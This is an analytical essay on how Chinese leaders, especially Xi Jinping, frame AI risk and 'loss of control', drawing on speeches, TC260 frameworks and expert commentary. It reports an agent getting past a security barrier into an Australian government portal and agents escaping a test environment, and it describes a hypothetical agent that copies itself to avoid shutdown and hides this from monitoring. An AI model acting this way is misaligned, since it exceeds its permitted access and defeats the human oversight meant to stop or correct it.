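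In July, Lu wrote that China still focused on the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build their products. Arcesati mentioned media reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open-source models, but could not tell whether the motive was fear of misbehaving AI or of losing know-how to competitors.

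Open models also complicate Xi's proposals. Schaefer observed that releasing them becomes riskier as they grow more powerful, and that Xi nonetheless repeated China's commitment to open source. A developer cannot switch off a model that people have downloaded and are running on their own machines, so an emergency response system would have to find and contain every dangerous copy, many of them outside China.

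The specialists broadly agree that something has changed, but they were all interpreting the same speech at about the same time, so their agreement should not count as three separate findings.

### Why the warnings might have come when they did

Lu's main explanation is that Chinese companies have nearly caught up with American ones. When Chinese models lagged behind, she argues, officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate how companies used them. A country with weaker models can expect others to run into the worst dangers first, but it is less able to expect this as it approaches the frontier. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference, and the news caused an uproar among American policymakers.

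This account fits the gradual change in Xi's language since early 2025, but it explains a general rise in concern better than it explains his choice of words. More capable models also make fraud, espionage and cyberattacks easier, so a leader who worried only about people misusing AI would have become more anxious over the same period.

Cyber capabilities may have brought the two fears together. On 5 October 2026, state television covered the American talks and the behaviour of AI agents in a single programme, *中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV, 2026). It reported that a security barrier had blocked an OpenAI agent as it collected Australian health data in June. The agent found a way around the barrier, entered a government data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia in September. The programme also reported that OpenAI's agents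 had broken out of a test environment in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Such cases show why rival governments might want a channel for AI incidents. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network without being told to, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether it was a malfunction or an attack by the United States. CCTV compared the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

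But the dates do not support the idea that these incidents caused Xi's change of tone. He, or the editors of his speech, had warned of technology slipping out of control before either incident, and the Australian case became public only after the Shanghai speech. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that the two countries had agreed to the channel in principle as early as May. The incidents more likely strengthened an existing concern.

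The programme also took its examples of AI going wrong from the United States, including a military intelligence system that had mistaken a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. The programme described anxiety about "AI doomsday" in American society. Chinese viewers learned that autonomous AI can be dangerous, but could easily have concluded that the danger comes from American companies and generals.

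Scientists' advice is another possible cause. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo at the April 2025 session and made policy suggestions. The readout omits what he said, so outsiders cannot tell whether he discussed loss of control. Gao Wen, who has written about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, lectured at the 2018 session, but Xi's published remarks that day did not raise similar concerns. Since the leadership usually settles its view before a session, any scientist who changed Xi's mind probably did so in a less formal setting.

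Xi may also want China to be accepted as a leader in governing AI. At the Shanghai conference, he celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in the city and which Schaefer sees as a bid to compete with the United States. Lu pointed out that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed a call in 2025 for binding international limits on AI. If China wants influence over such people, and customers for its models abroad, it has good reason to show that it understands their fears. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic".

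Ambition abroad helps explain why Xi chose such a public stage, and why he returned to the subject with Trump, who opposes global regulation of AI. It does not easily explain the speeches to the Politburo and to Chinese scientists, which were not aimed mainly at foreigners. The rising power of Chinese models more convincingly explains why the concern grew, though China's leaders could also want credit for voicing it.

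### The dangers Xi has not described

Xi has given his officials concrete examples when discussing jobs and public opinion. He told them to look for households in which nobody had work, and he told the story of rebels who hid a prophecy in a fish. He has given no comparable examples of loss of control. In the texts from April 2025 to November 2026, he does not describe an AI system copying itself, resisting shutdown or deceiving its operators, or say how many people might be hurt. His warnings about control are equally consistent with fear of an extinction-level catastrophe and fear of a series of expensive accidents.

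A defender of this case could reply that large policies in China often begin with a few words. Employment was one item in a list in 2018 and the subject of an 18-task plan eight years later, and loss of control may be starting the same way. That is quite possible, but it would mean that the concern is rising quickly, not that it already ranks with risks for which officials have detailed instructions.

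There is no reference to engineered pathogens, or to terrorists using AI to make them, in the April 2025 readout, the January and Shanghai speeches, or the readouts of the September and November meetings. Xi mentioned biomanufacturing in January, but only as an industry he wants China to develop. "Malicious use" is broad enough to include a biological attack, and the reported plan to discuss open-source tools and non-state groups in May may have covered one, but Xi does not make the connection in any of these texts.

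The record contains one important exception, which concerns military catastrophe. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Nover 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). CCTV reminded viewers of the pledge in October 2026, adding that the two presidents had promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. If Bessent's account is accurate, Xi has since accepted a similar principle for military decisions in general.

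The nuclear pledge shows that Xi will discuss the most extreme dangers when they concern weapons. It is poor evidence of a change in 2026, since he made it more than a year before he is known to have spoken of AI escaping control. It also addresses a different problem, because a government that lets a computer decide whether to launch its missiles gives up control on purpose and can prevent the danger by refusing.

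## What Chinese leaders mean by "control" and "loss of control"

Whether Xi's 2026 warnings reflect a fear of catastrophe depends on what he thinks could get out of control. If he means public opinion, or a society thrown into disorder by AI, the warnings continue the Party's older worry about unrest. He may instead mean AI systems themselves, which would be a new worry, though it could still be about expensive accidents. The wording of his speeches suggests he means the systems. China's standards documents go further and describe an AI that competes with people for control, but technical experts wrote them, and the documents use "loss of control" (失控) for several different things.

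### What "controllable" and "safe" can mean

Arcesati listed political, cybersecurity and supply-chain senses of "controllable" (可控). The word can also mean that people can command a machine. All four concerns appear in official texts. The examples below on attacks and supply come from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which the standards committee has updated every September since. The example on content comes from the 2025 edition, which Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes in Chinese and English.

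| Kind of control | Example of losing it | Official wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | A chatbot describes the 1989 crackdown in Beijing | Guardrails "ensure the controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content" | Tsinghua CISS |
| Security against attack | A vandal alters a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it | Attackers can "subtly mislead, influence and even manipulate AI models" | TC260 |
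| Domestic supply | A foreign government stops sales of advanced chips to China | Some countries may "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain" | TC260 |
| Human command | An agent keeps working after its operator tells it to stop | Governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Xi |

Of the sentences on attacks, supply and content, only the one on content contains the word 可控 (as 可控性, "controllability"), and it is not about AI escaping human control. A company could satisfy it with a chatbot that never mentions forbidden history, even if the company had no dependable way to shut the system down.

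The slogan that technology must be "safe, reliable and controllable" is weak evidence of a new fear of losing control of AI, because Xi was using almost the same words in 2018. *AI Safety in China #20*, from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, nevertheless took the slogan's appearance in an essay on national security as a hint of that concern.

The word 安全 causes a similar problem, because it means both safety from accidents and security against enemies. In Shanghai, Xi used it for safety when he promised to keep AI "safe, secure and controllable", and for security when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The full Chinese title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) contains the word twice, and the English translation has first "cybersecurity" and then "safety".

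Central Committee texts have the same ambiguity. In 2024 the Committee's Third Plenum promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the English version quoted in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese text could refer to testing AI for dangerous behaviour, as an English reader will probably assume, but it could equally refer to protecting AI from hackers or keeping harmful political content out of it.

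### The Shanghai speech in Chinese and English

Xi calls for measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施) in both the official Chinese and English texts of his July 2026 speech, without specifying who might lose control of what. But the sentence begins with the speed of AI's progress. He also demands that AI be under the control of 人类, "humankind". In January he had spoken of technology getting out of control. None of these sentences is about the public getting out of control, so the wording gives little support to the idea that Xi means social disorder.

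Someone who holds that view could reply that in China, human control ultimately means the Party's control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) makes this connection when it lists among the Party's fears that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. That is probably right, but it only gives the Party a selfish reason to fear AI escaping control. It doesn't show that leaders who warn about losing control of AI are really talking about losing control of the public.

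Elsewhere, Xi sounds more cautious in the English text than in the Chinese. In Chinese, he said that China gives equal weight to development and 安全 (发展和安全并重). In the English text, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", with no mention of giving development equal weight.

The translators also turned 安全、可靠、可控 into "safe, secure and controllable". The middle word, 可靠, means "reliable", so the English leaves out the term that best fits the ordinary engineering worry that machines break down.

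### Inherent and secondary risks

In Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), 内生 literally means "arising from within" and 衍生 means "derived". If a hospital's AI model produces a fabricated diagnosis, that is an inherent risk, whereas job losses among clerks whose paperwork the model can do are a secondary risk. The Chinese word 衍生 does not mean "less important", as "secondary" can in English, so the phrase doesn't suggest that Xi ranks job losses below technical faults.

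Xi did not define either term, but TC260 uses both. In its 2024 framework, inherent risks include opaque reasoning, biased or poisoned data, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and hidden backdoors. They also include foreign export restrictions that cut off chip supplies. The framework lists fraud, cyberattacks and help with making weapons separately, as risks of using AI.

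In 2025 the committee added a third class of risks, for wider effects on society and the environment (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). In English, these were called "derivative" risks. The English contents page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another for the same Chinese word, 衍生. The derivative risks in the 2025 edition include job losses, challenges to social order, and an AI that tries to break free of human control (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

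If Xi borrowed the committee's vocabulary, his "secondary" risks include AI that seeks power, as well as unemployment. Arcesati's suggestion that he was worried about flaws in model design is still plausible, because the committee lists such flaws as inherent risks. But the word "inherent" alone isn't evidence that he was thinking of machines with aims of their own. He may also have been using "inherent" and "secondary" loosely.

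### Where the safety frameworks put loss of control

In its 2024 framework, TC260 describes two very different kinds of loss of control. For AI used in finance, energy, transport and daily life, it warns of "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks". A self-driving car that swerves after someone tampers with its sensors would be an example. Under "ethical risks", TC260 warns that AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans".

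The entry immediately before the one on a machine takeover is about "traditional social order". It covers changing views of employment, having children and education, and is the closest the 2024 edition comes to discussing jobs. The committee did not indicate which of the two mattered more.

The 2025 edition classes all three concerns as derivative risks. Jobs now have their own entry, which warns of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor", in Jiang's translation. The entry on runaway AI adds the possibility of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence".

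The framework also gained a general principle on loss of control, but none on jobs or social order. The new principle calls for strictly preventing loss-of-control risks that "could threaten the survival and development of humanity". An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first, Sheehan and Singer report, and the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

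But the same edition also has an entry that uses 失控 for loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists might obtain through AI. In that case the AI does what its user asks, and governments lose control of dangerous knowledge. The Chinese heading for the entry on runaway AI uses 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", rather than 失控, although the English version uses "loss of control" in both headings. A leader who warns of 失控 might therefore mean that terrorists could misuse AI.

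The preface to the 2026 edition warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. The committee says people need to watch whether the technology's pace and direction will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. A new appendix covers AI agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in an interview reposted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that what agents do online can now have effects in the physical world.

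The frameworks do not show how the Party ranks these dangers. The 2025 edition has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, but these grade AI systems by their use, intelligence and scale. Sheehan and Singer count nearly 30 risks in that edition and leave open how the Party ranks them. They note that politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that to change.

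### Three ways to lose control of a machine

According to Tsinghua CISS, Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of loss of control as of December 2025. In its glossary, CISS proposes that people have lost control of a system if it does not work towards the goals they intended, or if they cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. This definition is broad enough to cover three different fears.

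On the *operational* reading, leaders fear that systems will fail in ways nobody predicted. For example, a trading agent might misread a price and sell a bank's shares in seconds, and other agents might copy it. Much of the practical work of Chinese standards bodies addresses failures like this. TC260's 90-page report on AI agents deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

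Xi's remedies of monitoring, early warning and emergency response fit this reading well, since a government would want them for any dangerous machinery. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a Chinese standards body published guidelines on AI emergencies in 2025 that referred only briefly to the risks of the most advanced models.

On the *alignment* reading, the fear is that a system will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website running at all costs. The agent learns that engineers plan to switch it off for an upgrade, so it copies itself to another server to keep the site up. Nothing has broken, and the agent may be working very well. Monitoring is also less dependable than with an ordinary fault, because an agent with a reason to avoid being stopped may hide what it is doing.

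Chinese specialists do use 失控 in this sense. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, added loss of control to its safety tests in February 2026, under the same heading as self-awareness and deception. Two months later, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed an international statement in London that was mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons but also warned of losing control over increasingly autonomous AI. The Chinese version, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), uses 失控 for "loss of control".

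The *wider* reading is that people surrender their judgement to machines that work as intended, which is the danger described in the *Qiushi* commentary on AI as a tool. The glossary's definition would cover some of these cases, because a radiologist too out of practice to spot the AI's mistakes cannot supervise it effectively. Two of Xi's questions in Shanghai also fit this reading: how people should get along with machines that have begun to think, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions.

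How much control people need is also debatable. The glossary draws on two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the particular acts. By analogy, a company that trained an agent, equipped it and planned its work would have overall control of it, even if the agent broke into a hospital's network on its own initiative. The company would not have had effective control of the break-in. An official using this stricter test would conclude that people lose control of AI agents very often.

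### Do the leaders fear misaligned AI?

In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati wrote that neither the Shanghai speech nor other policy signals made it clear that China's leaders share researchers' concern about alignment. She also contrasted the *Qiushi* commentary's wider idea of human control with the emphasis on superintelligence in international, especially Western, debates.

Other evidence supports her. One major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely, but their discussions often seem to have little influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It is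 therefore risky to assume that China's leaders agree with its computer scientists.

Chinese leaders probably know what specialists mean by 失控 ("loss of control"), because the idea of misaligned AI has reached the top of the Chinese system by several routes. In 2023 the government signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin). Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, warned publicly that summer that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

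Premier Li Qiang, the second most senior person in the Chinese system, warned in June 2026 that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). He was speaking at the Summer Davos, a business forum in Dalian. The OECD's page is an AI-generated summary, so the phrase may not be exact. If it is close, Li was talking about people losing control of AI, and he listed disruption to jobs as another risk.

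In Shanghai, Xi demanded that AI always remain under human control (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). The principle on loss of control in the committee's 2025 framework ends with the same Chinese words, immediately after words about threats to humanity's survival.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same clause had already appeared in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in a passage about making AI more explainable and predictable. That context fits the operational reading better. Xi also left out the committee's reference to human survival.

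Leaders' influence on the committee is easier to trace. The 2026 framework opens by quoting a sentence from Xi's speech word for word, and its drafters set out to answer the four questions he had asked. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that they also adopted the heading of his point on risk as a guiding principle.

This doesn't show that Xi shares the committee's definitions. Bodies under the Cyberspace Administration produced the framework, a non-binding technical guide, with help from universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Its drafters evidently thought that warnings about self-improving AI were compatible with Xi's position, and they were well placed to judge because the Cyberspace Administration has close ties to him. But they could have defined his vague phrase without knowing what he meant by it.

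The leaders have probably heard of misaligned AI and consider it possible, but no good evidence shows that they mainly mean this by loss of control. Xi may not distinguish sharply between a system that breaks down and one that pursues the wrong goal, and he doesn't need to for his speeches. The distinction would matter more for government funding. Arcesati suggested watching whether the Shanghai speech leads to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. Stricter rules could be a response to any of the three fears, but a large state programme to study why models deceive people or resist shutdown would be hard to explain unless the leaders took misalignment seriously.

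## What wording, order and audience show about priorities

Xi's meaning is often unclear, but readers can more easily check which dangers he mentions, at what point in a speech and to whom. Eight texts by Xi and Premier Li Qiang, from 2018 to 2026, show no simple ranking of their worries. All seven texts that are mainly about AI or technology mention ethics, and none of them mentions social disorder. Only two of the eight mention AI's effect on employment, and only two, both from 2026, use the term "loss of control" (失控).

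The comparison is better evidence of how Chinese leaders divide subjects between occasions than of their priorities. They seem to treat lost jobs as a matter of economic policy. They demand "human control" mainly when speaking to foreign audiences, although Xi has also warned Chinese officials about runaway technology.

### Eight texts under the same rules

The fullest account of Xi's 2018 letter to the World AI Conference is *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter to 2018 World Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (SHEITC). DigiChina translated the readout of the Politburo's first session on AI, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated Xinhua's readout of the second. Geopolitechs (2025) has an English version of the readout of Li's July 2025 speech to the conference.

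The other four texts, all from 2026, are the *Qiushi* version of Xi's January speech on future industries, Li Qiang's *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), the full text of Xi's 8 July speech to scientists and officials (Hubei Daily, 2026), and the official English text of his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026).

Anyone can repeat the count with these rules:

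1. Count only the leader's words, or the official account of them. Leave out headlines, greetings, attendance lists and translators' notes.
2. Record a risk if the leader presents it as a problem that AI may cause, or asks for safeguards against it. In the January and 8 July speeches, accept problems caused by new technology in general. A call for more jobs is not a warning about jobs, and a call for AI in policing is not a warning about unrest.
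3. Record "loss of control" only where the leader uses the term. Note separately any demand for human control, and any use of "controllable", which has several other meanings.
4. For the share of words, count the whole of every sentence that contains a danger or a safeguard, such as a law, an ethical standard or a warning system. Leave out general phrases about governance or about balancing development and safety, complaints about other countries' security policies, and unequal access to AI.
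5. Divide by the length of the text, in words for English and in characters for Chinese.

The work report covers all government business, so word shares from it would not be comparable with those from the other texts. The tables record only its treatment of AI and jobs.

| Text | Audience | Form | Where risk comes | Share on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's letter, September 2018 | Chinese and foreign conference guests | Summary | Second of six sentences | 20% (36 of 184 words) |
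| Xi at the first AI session, October 2018 | Politburo | Readout | Last of four paragraphs | 7% (75 of 1,040 words) |
| Xi at the second AI session, April 2025 | Politburo | Readout | Fifth of six paragraphs | 13% (74 of 580 words) |
| Li at the AI conference, July 2025 | Chinese and foreign conference guests | Readout | End of the introduction | 13% (49 of 392 words) |
| Xi on future industries, January 2026 | Politburo | *Qiushi* text | Last of five points | 5% (82 of about 1,690 characters) |
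| Li's work report, March 2026 | National legislature | Full text | Fourth part, on the year's tasks | Not counted |
| Xi to scientists, 8 July 2026 | About 4,300 scientists and officials | Full text | Last of six points | 6% (220 of about 3,400 characters) |
| Xi in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | Chinese and foreign conference guests | Full text | Second of four points, and near the end | 14% (195 of 1,351 words) |

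| Text | Jobs | Social order | Ethics | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, 2018 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| First AI session, 2018 | No | No | Yes | No | "Controllable" only |
| Second AI session, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | "Controllable" only |
| Li at the conference, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | Human control |
| Future industries, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes, of data | Yes, for new technology in general |
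| Work report, 2026 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Speech to scientists, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | "Controllable" only |
| Shanghai, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The shares are rough. Counting Xi's remark that AI should be a trusted tool as a safeguard, and his general reference to "challenges to governance" as a danger, would raise the figure for Shanghai from 14% to 16%, so differences of two or three points mean little.

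The larger differences among the recent texts depend mostly on the subject. Xi spent 5% or 6% of his words on risk when he spoke about new industries or about science as a whole. In the three texts from 2025 and 2026 that are only about AI, the share was 13% or 14%, whether the audience was the Politburo or an international conference.

The order of topics depends more on the audience. In all four of his speeches to the Politburo and to scientists, Xi discussed risk at or near the end. He moved it to second only in Shanghai, a change Xiaomeng Lu noticed in DigiChina's forum on the speech. In his speech to scientists nine days earlier, it was the last of six points, after research, industry, young scientists, spending and research evaluation.

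### Why jobs are missing from speeches about AI

Li Qiang mentions jobs in only some of his statements on AI. In 2018, as the Party's leader in Shanghai, he read Xi's letter aloud at the conference, SHEITC reports, so he presumably read out its reference to employment. When he spoke at the same conference as premier in July 2025, he did not mention jobs. But in March 2026 he promised the legislature that he would address the employment challenges AI brings and use the technology to create jobs, according to MLex's *China pledges to harness AI for job creation in 2026 policy agenda* (2026).

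Li's statements probably differed because of the occasion, not because he changed his mind. In July he was opening a conference on AI, and in March he was presenting the government's economic plans. The other texts also vary with their subject. The speeches on AI and technology do not list job losses among the risks, although the 2018 letter does, while the State Council's employment documents have covered AI in growing detail since 2024. The leaders seem to treat jobs as a matter of economic policy, and AI safety as a matter of misuse, ethics and control.

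Even in the work report, AI is a small part of the employment problem. When Li listed the country's difficulties, he admitted that finding work and earning more had become harder, but he did not connect this with AI. He explained the unemployment target by citing "pronounced structural pressures".

Officials have numerical targets for employment, including yearly ones for unemployment and new urban jobs, but none for AI safety. The five-year plan that Li presented has 20 main indicators. Seven concern people's well-being, including employment, and the two on security concern food and energy production. None measures whether AI is safe. These targets don't show how much the leaders fear automation, but officials who neglect jobs will have to explain the employment figures, and there is no equivalent figure for loss of control over AI.

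Leaders could also be leaving jobs out because the subject is embarrassing. A leader who wants companies to adopt AI has a reason not to mention layoffs in the same speech. Xi's phrase "unprecedented risks" sounds more alarming than a sentence about lost jobs, but it is vaguer and threatens nobody in particular. Embarrassment may well have influenced some speeches, though it fits the work report less well, because Li raised jobs there, in one of the most closely watched speeches of the year.

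Xi's omission of unemployment is better evidence of his priorities in the January and Shanghai speeches, where he listed other dangers, than in the April 2025 readout, where he named no specific danger. Even in the speeches, "secondary risks" would include unemployment if Xi was using the term as China's standards committee does.

Social order is more completely absent. Xi and Li do not present unrest, rumours or subversion as a risk of AI in any of the seven texts on AI and technology. China's AI rules, by contrast, cover the disruption of social order at length. The leaders apparently leave this subject to the internet regulator and the security services, or raise it in speeches about the media. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they don't care about unrest, but it counts against reading Xi's warnings about AI as mainly about unrest.

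### What the leaders tell foreigners

In July 2025 Li told the conference in Shanghai that the risks of AI had attracted wide attention, and that people should harness and control the technology however it evolved. He then proposed wider access to AI, joint research and joint governance, according to Geopolitechs. The governance proposal included the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was established a year later.

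The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points. The tenth, on safety, covers risk assessments, testing, emergency response and sharing information about threats. The plan has points on energy use, data and the rights of women and children, but none on employment.

News coverage can make such speeches seem broader than they were. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* lists misinformation, the impact on employment and the possible loss of control over the technology among the questions AI has raised, but these examples are the report's own and do not appear in the readout of Li's speech. The report also quotes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who compared the situation to keeping a tiger cub as a pet. Li's sentence about human control was mild by comparison, and he was speaking at an event where prominent foreign guests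 had come to discuss the same danger.

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, had used more vivid language at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, but only in reply to a question. In his prepared address, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (Ding, 2025), he mentioned AI three times and did not describe it as dangerous. He presented it as a source of growth, an area where poor countries were falling further behind, and something developing countries needed help to build.

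Someone then asked Ding how AI could serve all of humanity. According to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he compared developing AI to driving on an expressway, where drivers who are unsure of their brakes do not feel safe accelerating. He warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people fail to act on. He said that with strong rules, AI could be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's box".

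Ding warned of an international race and called for the United Nations to play a central role in preventing it. He cited the UN's experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity, which suggests he thought AI might do harm on a similar scale, though he did not say what the harm would be. The argument also suited China. Ding spoke the day after Trump returned to office, and promised that China would not engage in "excessive international competition".

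China's leaders sometimes discuss AI's effect on jobs with foreigners, though neither Li nor Ding mentioned job losses on these occasions. Xi raised employment in his 2018 letter. If the OECD's summary of Li's remarks in Dalian in June 2026 is accurate, he raised jobs and loss of control together before a largely foreign audience, which he had not done in either of his speeches in the table.

Home and foreign audiences are also less distinct than the table suggests. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati pointed out that Xi was addressing both the nation and the world in Shanghai. Chinese officials would have studied that speech as closely as any given to them alone. Foreign members of China's scientific academies also heard Xi's 8 July speech, and foreign analysts read every readout of a Politburo study session.

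### How much of the talk about human control is diplomacy?

China gives up nothing by demanding that AI stay under human control, because no government is arguing against it. Chinese leaders can use the demand to appear responsible without promising to delay a model or let foreigners inspect a laboratory. They can also use it to appeal to countries that distrust American technology companies.

The choice of audience supports this view. In the eight texts, the leaders demanded human control only in Li's 2025 speech and Xi's Shanghai speech, both given to international audiences. Xi's clause goes back to the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which China wrote for other governments. Xinhua also included the demand in its short English account of the Shanghai speech, *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (Qi, 2026), so it reached foreign readers who saw only that summary.

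Much of the Shanghai speech was diplomatic. Xi spent about 28% of it on global governance, China's international initiatives and help for developing countries, twice as much as on risk. He offered 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) described the speech as a vision of AI diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, wrote in its forum that China was seeking friends in "the far larger rest" of the world, and that China's language about diversity was not aimed at policymakers in Washington.

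But Chinese officials heard most of the other language about risk before foreign audiences did. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" to the Politburo in April 2025, and almost the same words appeared three months later in the action plan for foreign governments. At the April session he also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, more than a year before he recommended them to the world in Shanghai. In DigiChina's forum on that session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted similar mechanisms in Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025. So these proposals probably came from the ordinary work of Chinese officials.

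At least one phrase, however, came from abroad. In the same forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace traced Xi's description of AI as a "public good" to international statements, including one that scientists signed in Venice in 2024. Foreign ideas about AI do reach Xi's speechwriters, but a leader can adopt an idea from abroad and still believe it.

The warning to the Politburo in January 2026 about technology slipping out of control is harder to explain as diplomacy. It was missing from the readout and first appeared in *Qiushi*, a Chinese-language journal for Party officials, which is an indirect way to impress foreign governments. *Qiushi* printed the speech only after Xi and Trump had met in May and their governments had agreed to talk about AI, so the editors may have added or kept the phrase with those talks in mind. But that would not explain why they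 put it in a general instruction to officials about new industries.

Xi's speech of 8 July is a similar case. Xinhua's readout leaves out his warning about AI's "double-edged sword" effect. Xi named AI and the life sciences as areas that needed clear ethical standards, but the readout has only "key areas", and its paragraph on safety does not mention AI. Hubei Daily printed the readout on the same page as the full text, so Xinhua was not hiding anything. But if the warning had been meant mainly to reassure foreigners, it would have been odd for Xinhua to leave it out of the summary.

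Xi also asks different things of his two audiences. In Shanghai he called on all countries to guard against abuse and loss of control, which gave no one a clear duty. In January he told officials who answer to him to find effective ways of regulating new technology and to build the warning systems. Those officials are responsible for carrying out the instructions, though they may do so slowly or badly.

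The phrase "human control" is therefore partly diplomatic, and its frequent use abroad is weak evidence of how worried Xi is. His warnings to officials are better evidence of real concern. But they are shorter and less specific than his warning in Shanghai, and they come later in his speeches, so diplomacy may have led him to give the concern more prominence there than he gives it with domestic audiences.

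### Why the counts can mislead

Xi's 2018 letter has the highest share in the table, though it is the text in which he wrote least about risk. Its one sentence on the problems of AI makes up 20% of SHEITC's account of the letter and 24% of the shorter bilingual report from 新华网. If only the clause about problems counted, and not the rest of the sentence on opportunity and cooperation, the share in SHEITC's account would fall to about 10%. These figures don't show that Xi worried more about AI in 2018 than in 2026.

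A similar effect exaggerates the change between the two Politburo sessions. The share of the readout on risk rose from 7% in 2018 to 13% in 2025 because the second readout is much shorter. In translation, the sentences on risk take up 75 words in the first readout and 74 in the second. In 2018, Xinhua put these sentences at the end of a long paragraph on public services and policing, but in 2025 it gave them a paragraph of their own.

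Specialists in DigiChina's 2025 forum compared the wording instead of counting words, and came to different conclusions. Wagner and Zhou thought a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for a document at this level, and noted that China's leaders had never before called the risks of AI "unprecedented". They concluded that Xi had amplified existing policy without changing its direction. Singer called the text Xi's most direct acknowledgement of safety concerns to date.

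Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more struck by how little had changed. She noted that the readout did not mention generative AI, large language models, AI agents or superintelligence, although the technology had developed a great deal since 2018. The word count supports her on the amount of attention, but the other three are also right that the language became stronger, which a percentage cannot show.

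Searching for keywords would be worse. In the work report, "risk" mostly refers to property, local government debt and weak banks. Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026) reports that China would speed up the use of AI agents, then later mentions Li's promise to prevent risks in key areas and follows it with a line about real estate. In the April 2025 readout, "controllable" appears once in the slogan about safe AI and once in a call for China to make its own software and hardware. Counting the word would suggest two worries about control, but the second is about dependence on foreign suppliers.

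Repeated stock phrases are poor evidence that a leader's concern is growing. Xi has called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in four of the speeches in the table, beginning in April 2025, but after the first he was mostly repeating an established line. Officials can infer from the repetition that the line still holds. His additions, such as the dangers he named in January and the demand for human control in July, are more informative.

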